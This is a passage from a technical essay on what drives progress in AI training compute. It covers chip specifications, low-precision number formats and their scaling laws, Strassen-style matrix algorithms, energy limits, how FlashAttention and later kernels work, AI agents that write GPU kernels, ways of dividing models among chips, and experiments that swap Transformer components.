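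*Defying Moore* also describes a chip design called Galileo, which uses 12-nanometre transistors and specialised data paths. In simulation, it trained the benchmark models 2.2 times as fast on average as NVIDIA's 7-nanometre A100, although the two chips have about the same peak rate. The gain came from keeping the arithmetic units busy, so it counts as utilisation in the accounting identity. Galileo was only 1.1 times as fast as the 5-nanometre H100 in training, and it was slower on BERT. These gains did not require smaller transistors, but a simulated chip avoids many of the problems of a manufactured one.

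NVIDIA's main AI chip in 2025 was the B200, from its Blackwell generation. Rubin is its successor. Google's 2026 chips are the TPU 8t, for training, and the TPU 8i, for running finished models. The table combines specifications from NVIDIA, Dally, and *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). Peak rates are in petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations) per second at 4-bit precision and exclude the speedup from skipping zeros. Blackwell's peak is calculated from a Tom's Hardware report that Rubin's is 3.5 times as high.

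| Chip | Peak rate | Memory | Bandwidth | Operations per byte for full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | 10 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,250 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 35 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 1,820 |
| Google TPU 8t | 12.6 | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 1,930 |
| Google TPU 8i | 10.1 | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 1,170 |

Google's 2025 chip, Ironwood, has a peak of about 4.6 petaFLOP per second at higher precision, based on the 42.5 exaFLOP per second that Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists for a pod of 9,216 chips. The two 2026 designs, the 8t and the 8i, reflect the roofline model. Google gave the 8i less arithmetic throughput and more memory bandwidth than the 8t because moving data limits token generation more than arithmetic does.

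Much of the recent progress in chips comes from using shorter numbers, as a comparison of Rubin with the H100 shows. At 16 bits, Rubin's peak is 4 petaFLOP per second, about four times the H100's. According to Wccftech, Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 4.2 times as many as the H100, so it does slightly less 16-bit arithmetic per transistor. Its peak rises to 17.5 petaFLOP per second at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. Memory bandwidth rose 5.7-fold, which is the improvement that matters for a user waiting for single tokens from a 16-bit model.

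### Shorter numbers

A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its range and mantissa bits that set its precision. Shorter numbers speed up both the memory and compute sides of the roofline. They need less memory traffic and much smaller multiplier circuits, because a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so NVIDIA's 4-bit format also gives each small block of numbers a shared scale.

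Developers already train large models with 8-bit arithmetic. *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists DeepSeek-V3 among the successes and notes that such recipes keep some sensitive steps at higher precision. Training with 4 bits is harder. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, trained a model with 430 million parameters on 12.8 billion tokens. Its loss was 3.245 with 16-bit arithmetic and 3.280 with the best recipe that used 4 bits throughout. If the floor and exponent that Gundlach and colleagues fitted applied to this model, 4-bit training would need about 30% more compute to reach the 16-bit loss. A chip that runs twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8 would more than offset that extra compute.

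The trade-off may get worse with scale, because part of the error does not go away. In a toy example from Kim and colleagues, the best value for a weight is ¼, but the format can store only 0 or 1. The training program keeps an exact copy of the weight, rounds it to make predictions, and adjusts the exact copy. The rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 for as long as training lasts. Its average loss is 3/16, compared with 1/16 for a weight fixed at 0.

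The scaling law that Kim and colleagues propose allows for this:

L = (A(ρ_N N)^(−α) + B(ρ_D D)^(−β))^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The factors ρ_N and ρ_D reduce the effective size of the model and its dataset, which a developer can offset by using a larger model and more data. The two ε terms are the persistent errors from rounding in the forward pass, which makes the predictions, and the backward pass, which calculates the adjustments to the parameters. These errors do not depend on N or D, so they raise the lowest loss that scaling can reach. Lower precision is therefore an exception to the rule that physical compute does not change the constants of a scaling law.

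The compute multiplier from using 4 bits shrinks as training runs get larger. If 8-bit training is 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit training and 4-bit training is 3 times as fast, the law implies that the forward pass should move from 4 to 8 bits at around 10²⁰ FLOP, and that both passes should use 8 bits by about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

*Quartet* (2025) is more favourable to 4-bit training. Its scaling law, which includes no persistent error, implies that 4 bits would have been the best choice for popular models such as Llama 3. Kim and colleagues predicted the results of larger runs more accurately than *Quartet*'s law did, even on *Quartet*'s own published data, which supports their version. But their largest run used only about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so they had to extrapolate to about 250 times that much compute to place the second switching point, and a better rounding method could move it.

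### Faster algorithms for the same product

The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found that it takes fewer. If each matrix is divided into four blocks, the ordinary method multiplies eight pairs of blocks, and Strassen's method multiplies seven. The trick is to add blocks first and reuse the products. For example, the top-right block of the answer is A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, which Strassen computes as

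A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) + (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂

Both products also contribute to other blocks of the answer. Applying the method again inside each block reduces the total to about n^2.81 multiplications. Mathematicians have since proved that an exponent of about 2.37 is possible, but the algorithms that achieve it are faster only for matrices too large to use in practice.

AI systems have found further schemes for multiplying small matrices. Strassen's algorithm, applied twice, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 that works in arithmetic modulo 2, and in 2025 the company's AlphaEvolve found one with 48 for complex numbers. Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 saves 2%, before counting the extra additions.

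One round of Strassen's algorithm saves at most an eighth of the multiplications, which limits the speedup to a factor of 1.14. The extra additions do little arithmetic per byte, so memory bandwidth limits their speed. They also cause problems at low precision, because the sum of two 4-bit numbers often does not fit into 4 bits. DeepMind reported that algorithms AlphaTensor tailored to particular chips multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster.

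In principle, the advantage of Strassen's algorithm grows with matrix size, but the matrices in a Transformer grow too slowly for this to amount to a new curve. A hundred times the compute typically goes with ten times the parameters, and if depth and width grow together, the matrices become only about 2.2 times as wide. That allows about one more round of Strassen, for a further speedup of at most about 14%. The algorithm also gives the same product apart from rounding, so a model of a given size trained on given data reaches the same loss, and the exponent in the cost of a matrix product has no direct connection with the exponent in the scaling law.

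### How much room is left

Number formats gave the largest gain in Dally's accounting, and they have the least room left to improve. A 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) estimates from 366 training runs that the precision with the best value for money is between 4 and 8 bits over a wide range of budgets. Chip size is also limited, because a lithography machine can print a single chip of at most about 830 square millimetres. The B200 and Rubin each join two chips of nearly that size.

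Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the ceiling on energy efficiency for conventional digital chips. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The analysis assumed a range of plausible minimum values for each quantity, such as 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per 4-bit operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts for the voltage. Random draws from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4 bits, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100 after adjusting for precision. The one-standard-deviation range is about 40 to 1,000 times. With the exponent of 0.093 given earlier, 200 times the compute would cut the reducible loss by about 39%.

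The adjustment for precision adds to the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues assumed that a 4-bit operation ideally takes a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, but Rubin's peak rate is only 8.75 times higher at 4 bits than at 16. The estimate's inputs also reflect the technology as engineers understood it in 2023, much as the lithographers' k₁ reflected the factories of 1977. Dally looks less far ahead and expects a further tenfold gain from better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving less data.

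Energy is currently a small part of the cost of computing. According to Ho and colleagues, an H100 cost $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became free, computing at the H100's energy efficiency would become about 11 times cheaper. Any further fall in cost would require cheaper power or better energy efficiency.

Memory is harder to improve than arithmetic. Reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules in the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, so reading a 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 500 16-bit operations. NVIDIA launched Rubin with a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second and now specifies 19.2. At 5 picojoules per bit, using all of the 19.2 would take about 770 watts, more than an entire H100 uses, although newer memory probably needs less energy per bit. Memory on the processor itself is far faster, but even the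 TPU 8i has only 384 megabytes of it. Holding a 200-billion-parameter model in that memory at 4 bits per parameter would take about 260 chips.

### Optical and analogue chips

The energy ceiling applies only to what Ho and colleagues call the present hardware paradigm, which excludes analogue chips, optical chips, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible circuits that recover the energy they use for switching. In an analogue chip, a memory cell can store a weight as its electrical conductance. When the chip applies a voltage that represents an input, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire. The weights never move, which removes the traffic that slows token-by-token generation. An optical chip can do something similar with beams of light and components that dim or mix them.

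This would be a new paradigm in Dosi's sense for chip designers, who would have to deal with noise, variation between cells, and converters between digital and analogue signals that can use up much of the energy saved. For developers of language models it would be a refinement, as fin-shaped transistors were for computer designers. A Transformer would still compute the same matrix products, with more operations per joule and perhaps some additional noise that behaves like rounding error.

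Hardware can influence which models researchers choose. Matrix units suit a Transformer much better than an LSTM, because in training the Transformer processes a whole text at once through large matrix products, while the LSTM has to process it one token at a time. Analogue or optical chips could likewise favour an architecture that runs poorly on today's machines.

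## Engineering analysis: better kernels and networks

Large training runs typically achieve between a third and a half of their chips' peak arithmetic rate. The chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory, results from other chips, or slower steps to finish. Better kernels reduce the waiting inside a chip and better networks reduce the waiting between chips, so both mainly raise utilisation, which cannot exceed 100%. On the same hardware with the same arithmetic, a run at utilisation u can speed up by a factor of at most 1/u, which is 2.5× at 40% (the figure given earlier) and 1.8× at 55%.

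In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) groups kernels, ways of dividing work among chips and shorter number formats together, and argues that such optimisations always have a ceiling. For a fixed chip and training set-up, Byrnes guesses that engineers might get a 20-fold gain over a hasty first implementation, and perhaps a threefold gain even many months later. Byrnes rejects the idea that these gains grow exponentially, reaching 10× after two years, 100× after four and 1,000× after six.

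A reader commented on Byrnes's essay that every change of hardware calls for some re-optimisation, because using new chips' features well is itself an optimisation. Byrnes largely agrees and compares the work to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where you have to run as fast as you can to stay in the same place. If a company's utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it adds chips, and its engineers bring it back to 60%, their work makes training 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, but utilisation is no higher than before. A forecaster who multiplies that 1.5 by the growth in chips counts the same gain twice.

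Another commenter collected utilisation figures from published work.

| System | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 NVIDIA V100 | 30% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | about 12,000 NVIDIA chips | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | 16,000 NVIDIA H100 | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | 32,000 NVIDIA H100 | 39% |

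Developers do not all count operations the same way, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, the list shows no sustained rise. The combined rate of useful arithmetic rose about 16-fold between PaLM and Llama 4, entirely because of more and faster chips.

### How FlashAttention works

Attention, the step in which a Transformer relates tokens to one another, shows how much a better kernel can do. For every token, the model computes three short lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant one token is to another, it multiplies the first token's query by the second's key, number by number, and adds up the products. A function called softmax turns a token's scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The token's output is the weighted average of the values.

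A text of N tokens has N² attention scores. A standard implementation writes them all to the chip's main memory, reads them back to apply softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to average the values. Softmax does very little arithmetic per byte, so under the roofline bound, memory bandwidth limits its speed. NVIDIA's A100, the usual training chip of 2022, can read its main memory at 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Its on-chip memory is about ten times as fast, but each of the chip's 108 processors has only 192 kilobytes of it.

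Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, rearranged the calculation so that the scores never leave the processor. In outline, the kernel works like this:

1. It cuts the queries, keys and values into tiles small enough for on-chip memory.
2. It loads a tile of queries and a tile of keys and values, and computes the scores between them.
3. It adds these scores' contribution to a running softmax and discards them.
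4. When a row of queries has met every tile of keys, it has the final output for that row.
5. In training, the backward pass needs the weights again. The kernel recomputes them from the queries and keys instead of reading a stored copy.

The third step is the difficult one, because softmax divides by a total that the kernel does not have until it has processed the last tile. Programs also subtract the largest score from every score before taking exponentials, to avoid numbers too large to store, and the largest score may be in a later tile. In simplified form, FlashAttention handles both problems by keeping three quantities for each row: the largest score so far (m), the running total of the exponentials (ℓ), and the running weighted sum of the values (o). If the next tile raises the maximum from m to m′, the kernel multiplies the old ℓ and o by e^(m − m′) before adding the new terms. After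 the last tile, the output is o/ℓ.

Take three tokens with scores 1, 2 and 4 and values 10, 20 and 30, and put the first two in one tile. After that tile, m is 2, ℓ is e^(−1) + 1 = 1.368, and o is 10e^(−1) + 20 = 23.68. The second tile raises the maximum to 4, so the kernel multiplies both sums by e^(−2), or 0.135, and adds the third token:

ℓ = 0.185 + 1 = 1.185 and o = 3.2 + 30 = 33.2

The output is 33.2/1.185 = 28.0, the same value the ordinary formula gives when applied to all three tokens at once. Every step is an algebraic identity, so the result is exact apart from rounding. A model of a given size and training history therefore reaches the same loss with either kernel.

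Dao and colleagues measured the effect on the attention step of a medium-sized GPT-2 model, with texts of 1,024 tokens. Recomputation increased arithmetic by 13%, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Whole training runs sped up less. GPT-2 trained about 3× faster than with common implementations in 2022, and BERT trained 15% faster than an MLPerf benchmark record set with code that engineers had already tuned heavily.

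They also proved that no exact method can improve on FlashAttention's rate of growth in main-memory traffic for every size of on-chip memory. If the text's length is N, each query, key and value has d numbers, and the on-chip memory holds M numbers, FlashAttention's traffic grows in proportion to N²d²/M, whereas the standard method's grows in proportion to Nd + N². With d = 64 and M at about 50,000, the factor multiplying N² in FlashAttention's formula, d²/M, is about 0.08. Both the traffic and the arithmetic still grow with the square of the text's length.

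### New chips, new kernels

FlashAttention-2 reached up to 73% of peak throughput on the A100. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% on the A100's successor, the H100. The H100 can move data while its matrix units work, but the older kernel did not use this ability. The third version overlapped data movement with matrix products, and matrix products with softmax, and reached 75% on the H100.

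The move to NVIDIA's B200 required another redesign. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, explain why by counting clock cycles. For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, each with 128 numbers, one B200 processor needs

- 4 × 128³ / 8,192 = 1,024 cycles for the matrix products
- 128² / 16 = 1,024 cycles for the exponentials

The H100's matrix unit is half as fast per cycle, so the products took 2,048 cycles, which was long enough for the exponentials to finish. NVIDIA doubled the matrix rate but did not speed up the exponential unit, so softmax became as much of a bottleneck as the matrix products. Code that used the H100's matrix instructions would not run on the new chip.

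FlashAttention-4 computes some of the exponentials on the chip's ordinary multiply-and-add units, which would otherwise be partly idle. It writes the power as 2ⁿ × 2^f, where n is a whole number and f lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 2ⁿ only changes the exponent bits of a floating-point number, and a short polynomial gives the rest:

2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

For f = 0.5 this gives 1.4141; the true value is 1.4142. The kernel also skips rescaling when the maximum has barely changed, and corrects for this at the end. On the B200 it reaches 1,613 teraFLOP (10¹² operations) per second, or 71% of peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's kernel library. The *FlashAttention-4* blog post reports that NVIDIA has since adopted many of the same techniques and that the latest cuDNN performs similarly.

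The best attention kernel ran 2.2 times as fast on the B200 as on the H100, which is close to the ratio of the chips' peak rates. Without a new kernel, the new chip would have delivered much less of this gain, so comparing only the two results would wrongly credit the hardware with all of it. NVIDIA's later B300 computes exponentials twice as fast, which changes the balance again.

At 71% of the B200's peak speed, attention can become at most another 1.4× faster on that chip, and progress has slowed accordingly. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average improvement of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 across 24 test cases. The forward pass was 13% faster when every token could attend to every other, but 1.5% slower when tokens could attend only to earlier ones, as in a chatbot.

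### Amdahl's law and AI-written kernels

A faster kernel speeds up only its own share of a program. If a step takes a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the program as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) illustrates it. The coding agent that found the 48-multiplication scheme also found a better way to divide up a large matrix product in the Gemini models. The kernel became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. If the kernel took a fraction f of the training time, a speedup of s = 1.23 saves f × (1 − 1/1.23), or 0.187f. Setting that equal to 0.01 gives f = 0.053, so the kernel took about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have sped up training by less than 6%.

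AI agents have become much better at optimising kernels in 2026, and attention has been a favourite target because experts had already spent months on it. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) let an agent at NVIDIA work alone for seven days. It explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions of its attention kernel. The last version was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN, and it reached 1,668 teraFLOP per second, or 74% of peak. On short texts in which every token could attend to every other, it did no better than the experts' kernels.

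The amount of human direction such agents need is changing with the models. In July, *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) described contest entries in which agents with human-curated guidance produced faster kernels than agents working alone. By October, *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) described a general-purpose agent that started with little more than a target speed and a B200 and beat open-source libraries on 8 of 10 operations. Its average speedups on those eight ranged from 1.14× to 2.34×. A specialised system that used the same model with added tools and procedures reached 0.95 times JustGoal's speed when each task was to optimise one input size, but it still helped when a kernel had to handle every size. On the forward pass of attention, JustGoal reached 0.77 times the speed of FlashAttention-4.

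A month later, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Equip*, reported attention kernels that averaged 1.16 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 on the H200 (an H100 with more memory) and 1.46 times that of FlashAttention-4 on Blackwell chips. Their agent, KernelSeek, made 11,500 tool calls and received 162 human messages, mostly short questions such as whether a claimed limit came from the hardware or from the agent's own design. An average gain of 1.46 times is possible because FlashAttention-4 reaches 71% of peak only in its best case, and the tests included uneven batches, token-by-token generation and other cases in which attention kernels usually run far below peak. On input sizes taken from production systems, the new kernels averaged only 1.10 times the speed of FlashAttention-4.

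Gains for a whole model are smaller still. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) put kernels from five agents into complete models running on production software. Speedups were 1.6× to 6.6× on individual kernels but at most 1.25× on complete models, and only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes.

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, measured how a 70-billion-parameter Transformer spent its running time when answering queries. Library kernels that they classed as already optimal took 86% of the time, and steps that an AI-written kernel might improve took 9%. From that 9%, and the success rate and typical speedup of kernels written by GPT-5.6, they estimated an overall gain of 1.3%. For smaller Transformers the estimate was about 2.5%. A recommendation system could gain 8.6%,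 because it spends much of its time on table look-ups, which are less heavily optimised.

Those estimates assume that the library kernels can't be made faster, but the results on attention show that some can. If agents made the kernels behind 80% of the running time 10% faster, the whole model would run about 8% faster. That would save a company with a large computing bill a lot of money, but it is equivalent to only a few weeks of growth in the supply of chips.

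Some reported speedups are also spurious. Agarwal and colleagues found that KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, would accept an output of all zeros on 4 of 60 problems because the correct answers were so close to zero. One kernel with an apparent speedup of 283× filled in only 0.3% of its output.

Larger gains are available where nobody has optimised much. According to Google DeepMind's second *AlphaEvolve* post (2026), the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers while improving the model's quality. Speed can double when utilisation starts below 50%, which is common outside the leading laboratories.

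### Dividing a model among chips

A single chip would need thousands of years to train a large model, and the model would not fit in its memory. So engineers divide the work among many chips in four main ways, which they usually combine.

With data parallelism, each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and processes different text. The groups must add up their gradients, the adjustments that each batch of text implies for every parameter, before they update the model. This happens once per training step and involves a lot of data.

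Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. Each chip multiplies by its own slice, and the chips combine their partial results several times in every layer. A model with 126 layers, such as the largest Llama 3.1, needs hundreds of these exchanges for each batch it processes. Each exchange holds up the calculation until it finishes, so tensor parallelism needs very fast links and normally stays within one server or rack.

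Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to successive chips, like stations on an assembly line. Only the output of one stage has to travel to the next, which suits slower links. But the last chips have nothing to do at the start of a step, until the first outputs reach them. The first chips have nothing to do at the end of the forward pass, until gradients come back from the later stages. If a simple pipeline has p stages and the step's work comes in m pieces, the idle share is

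(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 16 stages, chips are idle 48% of the time when there are 16 pieces and 10% when there are 128. More elaborate schedules reduce idle time further by giving each chip several smaller groups of layers.

Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Experts are alternative sub-networks; some of the model's layers contain many of them, and each token uses only a few. Every token must travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts and back, so each chip sends data to many others at once.

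### Adding up the gradients

Data parallelism makes it easy to calculate how much a network matters. Consider a model with 70 billion parameters and a gradient of two bytes for each, or 140 gigabytes in all. Every chip has its own version and needs the sum of all of them. A common method is the ring all-reduce:

1. The n chips form a ring, and each cuts its gradients into n pieces.
2. Every chip sends a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own version and passes the sum on. After n − 1 rounds, each chip has the complete sum for one piece.
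3. The chips pass the completed pieces around the ring for another n − 1 rounds, until all of them have everything.

Each chip sends 1/n of the data in each round, so it sends 2(n − 1)/n × 140 gigabytes in total. For a large ring, this is close to 280 gigabytes. Sending this much takes about 5.6 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second per chip, the speed of a typical network connection between H100 servers, and about 0.6 seconds at 450 gigabytes per second, the speed of the links inside a server.

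The significance of a 5.6-second delay depends on how much arithmetic each step requires. A step of 4 million tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 4 million operations, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁸. The table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 40% of an H100's peak, and does no arithmetic while the gradients are in transit.

| | 1,024 chips | 8,192 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time for arithmetic | 4.1 s | 0.5 s |
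| Utilisation with 50 GB/s links | 17% | 3% |
| Utilisation with 450 GB/s links | 35% | 18% |

As chips are added, each has less arithmetic to do, but the ring takes almost the same time. On the slower network, eight times as many chips would complete a step only 1.6 times as fast. A better network can therefore raise both the number of chips in the accounting identity and their utilisation.

Real training runs avoid most of this delay without faster links. The gradients for the last layers are ready first, so chips can start sending them while computing the rest. Splitting each copy of the model among eight chips also leaves each chip with 17.5 gigabytes of gradients to add up, which takes 0.7 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second.

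### Network topologies

The pattern of links between chips, or topology, determines which of these exchanges are cheap.

| Topology | How it connects chips | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat tree | Layers of switches, with enough capacity towards the top for all chips to communicate at once | Any chip can reach any other at full speed | Many switches and cables, so builders often economise on the top layer |
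| Torus | Direct links to neighbouring chips in a grid whose edges wrap around | Cheap, and contains the rings that all-reduce needs | Data for distant chips must pass through many others |
| Rack-scale | Very fast switched links among all the chips in one rack | Suits tensor and expert parallelism | The rack's power, cooling and cabling limit its size |
| Optically switched | Movable mirrors direct light between blocks of chips | Operators can change the layout or replace a faulty block | Too slow to redirect individual messages |

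In a 16 × 16 × 16 torus of 4,096 chips, 512 links connect one half to the other. If all 2,048 chips in one half sent data to the other half, four chips would share each link. This hardly matters for a ring all-reduce, in which each chip communicates only with its neighbours, but it slows expert parallelism.

The designs can be combined. Google's TPU v4 system has 64 blocks of 64 chips, with a small grid of direct links inside each block and optical switches between the blocks. If a block fails, the switches can connect a spare in its place. NVIDIA's rack-scale systems connect 72 chips with very fast links, up from 8, and other networks, often fat trees, join the racks.

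### Measured effects on training

Meta combined these methods to train Llama 3.1. For the largest model, it used 16,384 H100s, with 8-way tensor parallelism inside each server, 16 pipeline stages, and 128 copies of the whole arrangement. Utilisation fell from 43% with 8,192 chips to 41% with 16,384 because Meta kept the total amount of text per step the same, which left each copy with half as much work to fill its pipeline. Doubling the number of chips therefore sped up training by about 1.9×.

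ByteDance's MegaScale is a more direct test of systems work. With a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 chips, the established Megatron-LM software reached 41% utilisation. ByteDance's changes to kernels, communication and data loading raised this to 55%, a gain of 1.34×. Because the chips were the same, this is a better measure of what engineers can add than a comparison between companies. The gain also closed more than half of the gap between 41% and two-thirds of peak, a level that even a well-tuned attention kernel exceeds only slightly.

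Reliability also affects the time factor in the identity. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time training because software detected faults and restarted the run quickly from saved copies.

### When more speed makes a different model practical

The ceiling of 1/u applies only if the arithmetic stays the same. Developers often use a faster kernel or network to train a model they could not have trained before, and the benefit then shows up in the model's results instead of its running time.

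FlashAttention's memory savings are clearest with long texts. With a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account) of 131,072 tokens, a single matrix of attention scores has 17 billion entries, which take up 34 gigabytes at two bytes each. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 128 such matrices in every layer. FlashAttention never stores these matrices, and the extra memory it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

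Dao and colleagues had already found that the longer contexts FlashAttention allows improved GPT-2's predictions and raised accuracy in classifying long documents by 6.4 points. They also tested it on Path-X, in which a model must judge whether a path connects two points in an image it receives as a sequence of 16,384 pixels. Earlier Transformers had done no better than the 50% expected from guessing, but a Transformer with FlashAttention reached 61.4%. The kernel produces the same output as standard attention for any given text, but the longer window it allows can lower the floor at which a model's loss stalls, as in the example of a model that sees only the last three words. By the earlier yardstick, a pure refinement had made possible a change that would itself count as a candidate for a new curve.

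Other changes made long contexts practical by altering the model itself. When a Transformer writes a reply, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. In the largest Llama 3.1, each set of keys and values serves 16 sets of queries, which reduces the memory they need in one full-length conversation from more than a terabyte to about 68 gigabytes. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, notes that an extreme version of this sharing, multi-query attention, attracted little interest when it appeared in 2019 because memory was not a serious constraint for the small models researchers tested it on. It became more valuable as models grew, whereas FlashAttention helped models of every size. Byrnes treats these long-context methods as a separate category from ordinary optimisations and considers them very important, but could not find a good measure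 of how much they contribute.

Mixture-of-experts models depend on networks in a similar way. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Moving tokens between servers to reach their experts took about as long as the arithmetic, so a simple implementation would have left the chips idle about half the time. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which had slower links than H100s because of American export controls. DeepSeek's engineers limited how many servers each token could visit and reserved part of every chip for communication, so that tokens could move while the arithmetic continued.

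Josephson gives 2.788 million H800 hours for DeepSeek-V3's final training run and 30.84 million H100 hours for the largest Llama 3.1, about 11 times as many. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, 14.8 and 15.6 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, DeepSeek-V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, counting only the parameters in use, and Llama needed 3.8 × 10²⁵, also about 11 times as many. Both runs averaged around a third of their chips' 16-bit peak, so almost the entire saving came from doing less arithmetic. DeepSeek's systems work did not raise utilisation above Meta's, but without it the sparse architecture would have lost much of its advantage to idle time.

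An architecture without good kernels can look worse than it is. Gated DeltaNet is an alternative to standard attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Experts had spent far less effort optimising it than FlashAttention. AVO made it up to 4.1 times as fast as the existing open-source kernels, and JustGoal averaged 2.34 times the library speed on its forward pass. A comparison of running times before those improvements would have favoured the Transformer partly because engineers had spent years optimising it. As agents make good kernels easier to produce, new architectures should be at less of a disadvantage.

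## Experiments that separate small improvements from changes of architecture

Measuring training compute in operations rather than hours removes the advantage that well-tuned kernels give the Transformer. Researchers can then train models of several sizes with and without a given change, and see whether its compute multiplier stays constant or grows with size. Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, did this for several of the main changes to language models between 2012 and 2023. Their final runs took three days on eight NVIDIA V100 chips, which limited them to very small models.

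### Swapping one component at a time

The team started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced single components with alternatives. They tried several learning rates, which set the size of the adjustments to the parameters, for each variant. They measured the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all of them reached.

| Change | What it affects | Compute multiplier |
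|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | Where the model rescales its internal numbers | 1.87 |
| SGD to AdamW | The rule that turns gradients into adjustments | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | How the model keeps track of word order | 1.44 |
| GeLU to SwiGLU | The non-linear step between matrix products | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm | The formula for rescaling | 1.09 |
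| Choice of learning-rate schedule | How the learning rate changes during training | under 1.05 |

The improvements saved less compute together than their separate gains implied. The team built a "Retro" Transformer with older choices for four components: normalisation, position encoding, the non-linear step and the learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would need 3.55 times less compute than the Retro one. The measured gain was 1.33×, or 2.7× when the team compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

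Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in the original Model T, because the rest of the car does not suit it. Swapping one part of a finished design can therefore exaggerate how much that part contributed to progress.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) worked in the opposite direction, adding components to a plain Transformer with about 50 million parameters, and its results fit this explanation. Layer normalisation gave a multiplier of 1.84 and rotary encoding 1.87. FlashAttention gave 1.06, although it leaves the calculation unchanged, so differences of a few percent are probably noise. These gains multiply to 3.65×, and the three components together gave 3.48×. The two teams tested different components, so the contrast between their results is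 only suggestive.

A compute multiplier also doesn't measure all the benefits of some components. Gundlach and colleagues point out that RMSNorm and better learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training more stable. A component that prevents a large run from failing can be worth far more than a compute multiplier of 1.09×.

### A steeper curve

To find out whether these gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern Transformers, Retro Transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design, they took the lowest loss at each level of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9, and fitted the scaling law to the remainder.

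| Design | A | Scaling exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
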